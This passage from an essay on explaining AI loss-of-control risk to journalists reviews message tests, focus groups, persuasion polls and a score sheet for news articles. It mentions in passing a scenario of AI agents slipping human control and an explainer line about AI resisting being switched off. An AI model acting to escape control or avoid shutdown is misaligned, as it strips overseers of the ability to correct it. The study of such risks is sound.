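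A method like this ranks messages only against each other. Somebody could understand and believe the message about extinction and still choose the one about their child. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could pull down the theme's result, and the researchers say this happened to mental health. Action is a sensible measure for the researchers, who work for organisations that campaign, advise on policy or run campaigns for others, but a reporter's readers don't have to take any action.

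Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the most recent test, in which focus groups turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July the script backed its warning by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. In August the consultancy replaced those citations with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified and no longer saw talk of catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

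This fits the earlier advice to offer an event that a reporter can check, but it comes from one consultancy's summary of focus groups, with no control group, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It is also unclear what participants thought had happened. They mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which lorries come to life and kill people. The August script had already mentioned Hollywood, so the comparisons may mean little, but a listener who thinks OpenAI's agents came to life has missed the step about goals. In the first round, people backed the six proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

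An older poll, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, gives reason for caution when measuring persuasion. It showed each participant one of eleven arguments and asked for their probability of doom before and after. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. One of the eleven was a dummy that claimed to show that AI might threaten humanity but argued only that AI could contribute a lot to making music. It did better than two of the real arguments at raising people's estimates, and participants rated it the third most compelling. A reader of the poll pointed out that participants may have meant it was a good argument about music.

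The argument that experts are worried was the worst at raising estimates in the poll, but the text on experts came second of four in Wilson's study, possibly because the two studies measured different things. Participants in the poll started from an average estimate of 24%, and the argument told them that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%. A reader who is alarmed that experts take the danger seriously can still lower their own estimate towards 5%.

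AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument but didn't test them. Hou and colleagues gave participants a short reading test after each article and excluded from the analysis anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right. Of the 100 people who read the warnings about catastrophe, 97 passed, yet the result on whether people might lose control of AI was inconclusive. Answering questions about a text is still easier than explaining an argument, because readers can often find the answer by remembering a phrase.

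### When more information isn't the answer

In science communication, the information-deficit model is the assumption that people reject a scientific claim because they lack information and will accept it once they have enough. Critics reply that people also weigh who is speaking, what they already believe and what they stand to lose. Wilson states the deficit assumption when he writes that his conversations with friends and family gave him the impression that scepticism about AI risk "stems from a lack of understanding of what the risks are".

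The experiments give him limited support. Field found that experts who knew the concepts were more worried, but his short readings barely changed anyone's mind. Some respondents had plainly understood what they read and thought it was poor. More background would not have answered the one who complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", or the one who objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph.

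Extra information can also lower people's estimates of the risk. In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 participants lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. In later rounds, without the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise. The first group was small, but it had seen more of the debate than later participants did. A balanced article might also lower readers' estimates, and that alone would not make it a failure.

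Trippenbach and colleagues reject the deficit model for a different reason. They think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers that don't affect them personally, and they suggest that many may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. They didn't examine any of these causes in their message test. Their theory, like the deficit model, also doesn't allow for the possibility that a sceptic listened and disagreed.

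The criticism matters more for a campaign than for an interview. A campaigner who supplies facts and gets no action has failed, but a reporter needs the facts to write an accurate article, whatever they end up believing. A method that only produces belief may also work for false claims. A reader of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post about a chatbot that argues for AI risk, asked whether it could also convince people of falsehoods, such as that vaccines are dangerous. The person who replied said the chatbot works because its arguments are sound, but also feared that someone could alter its instructions to argue for anything, and had kept them private.

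### What journalists understand

No published study seems to have tested whether journalists can explain the argument about losing control of AI. The surveys of journalists about AI cover its place in their own work. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed 1,004 British journalists about how they use AI, whether they see it as a threat or an opportunity for journalism, and their ethical concerns. Demirdiş surveyed 350 journalists in Turkey and found that worries about jobs and professional values tempered their optimism. *Is Fear Born of Ignorance* (2025) does include journalists' knowledge of AI, but uses it to explain their attitudes and their use of the tools.

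There is better evidence on how journalists and scientists get along. Dudo, Anderson and Bunshee (2024), in *The State of Science Reporting in Today's Digital Media Landscape*, surveyed journalists and scientists who had used SciLine, an American service that finds expert sources for reporters. Both groups mostly described their recent dealings as respectful and pleasant. Journalists tended to trust scientists more than scientists trusted them, though only half the scientists regularly looked into a journalist before agreeing to an interview. The report recommends telling scientists from the start how little influence they will have over the story.

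People who sign up for a matching service probably like such conversations more than most, so nervous researchers should discount their reported satisfaction a little. Satisfaction also doesn't show that the reporter understood the explanation. A friendly, grateful reporter may hang up with the wrong idea, and neither side will notice because both enjoyed the call. Both groups ranked listening to what others think about scientific issues among the least important goals of science communication. A researcher who shares that view will see little point in teach-back, which is mostly listening.

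### A score sheet for the published article

The sheet below gives an article up to two points on each of four questions, for a total of eight.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mechanism stated? | Only the conclusion | A cause, with no link to the danger | A reader could repeat why it might happen |
| Is the condition stated? | It sounds like today's AI | "Advanced" or "future" AI, unexplained | What would have to be true first, such as AI far more capable than people |
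| Is the uncertainty kept? | A forecast told as fact | A "could", or a number with no owner | Whose judgement it is, and how sure they are |
| Is a dissenter represented? | Nobody | Someone who dismisses the idea or attacks motives | Someone who rejects a particular step |

The sheet doesn't measure whether the article agrees with the researcher, so a sceptical article can score eight. It also doesn't detect factual errors, which need a separate check. The researcher is the wrong person to fill it in, because of the curse of knowledge: people who know a subject well struggle to judge what a newcomer would understand. A colleague from another field will do better, especially one who hasn't heard how the interview went.

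The article on expert opinion that Wilson gave his participants is a good test case because it is only about 300 words long and we know how its readers responded. The explainer, written much like a news feature, says that many experts fear losing control of AI. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord and an open letter signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders, and ends with a survey of AI researchers.

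It gets 0 for mechanism because it says that harms could build up gradually, as with climate change, but not what would cause them. It gets 1 for the condition because it mentions "advanced AI" and losing control "eventually" but doesn't say how such systems would differ from today's. It gets 2 for uncertainty because it reports that most of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or another catastrophe. It gets 0 for dissent because everyone in it is worried. The total is 3 out of 8.

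Someone checking the facts separately would also question its statement that people who know more about AI are generally more concerned. In Field's survey, the most concerned experts knew more about AI safety but slightly less about machine learning.

Of the 25 people who read this article, 20 said they were more concerned afterwards. The text about goals would get 2 for mechanism because it includes a sentence about being switched off, and 18 of its 25 readers said they were more concerned. If a newspaper article scored like the first one, the researcher could use the notes on the teach-back to decide what to change. If the reporter had restated the mechanism correctly, it was probably lost in the edit, so the next quotation should be harder to cut. If the reporter never restated it correctly, the explanation needs work.
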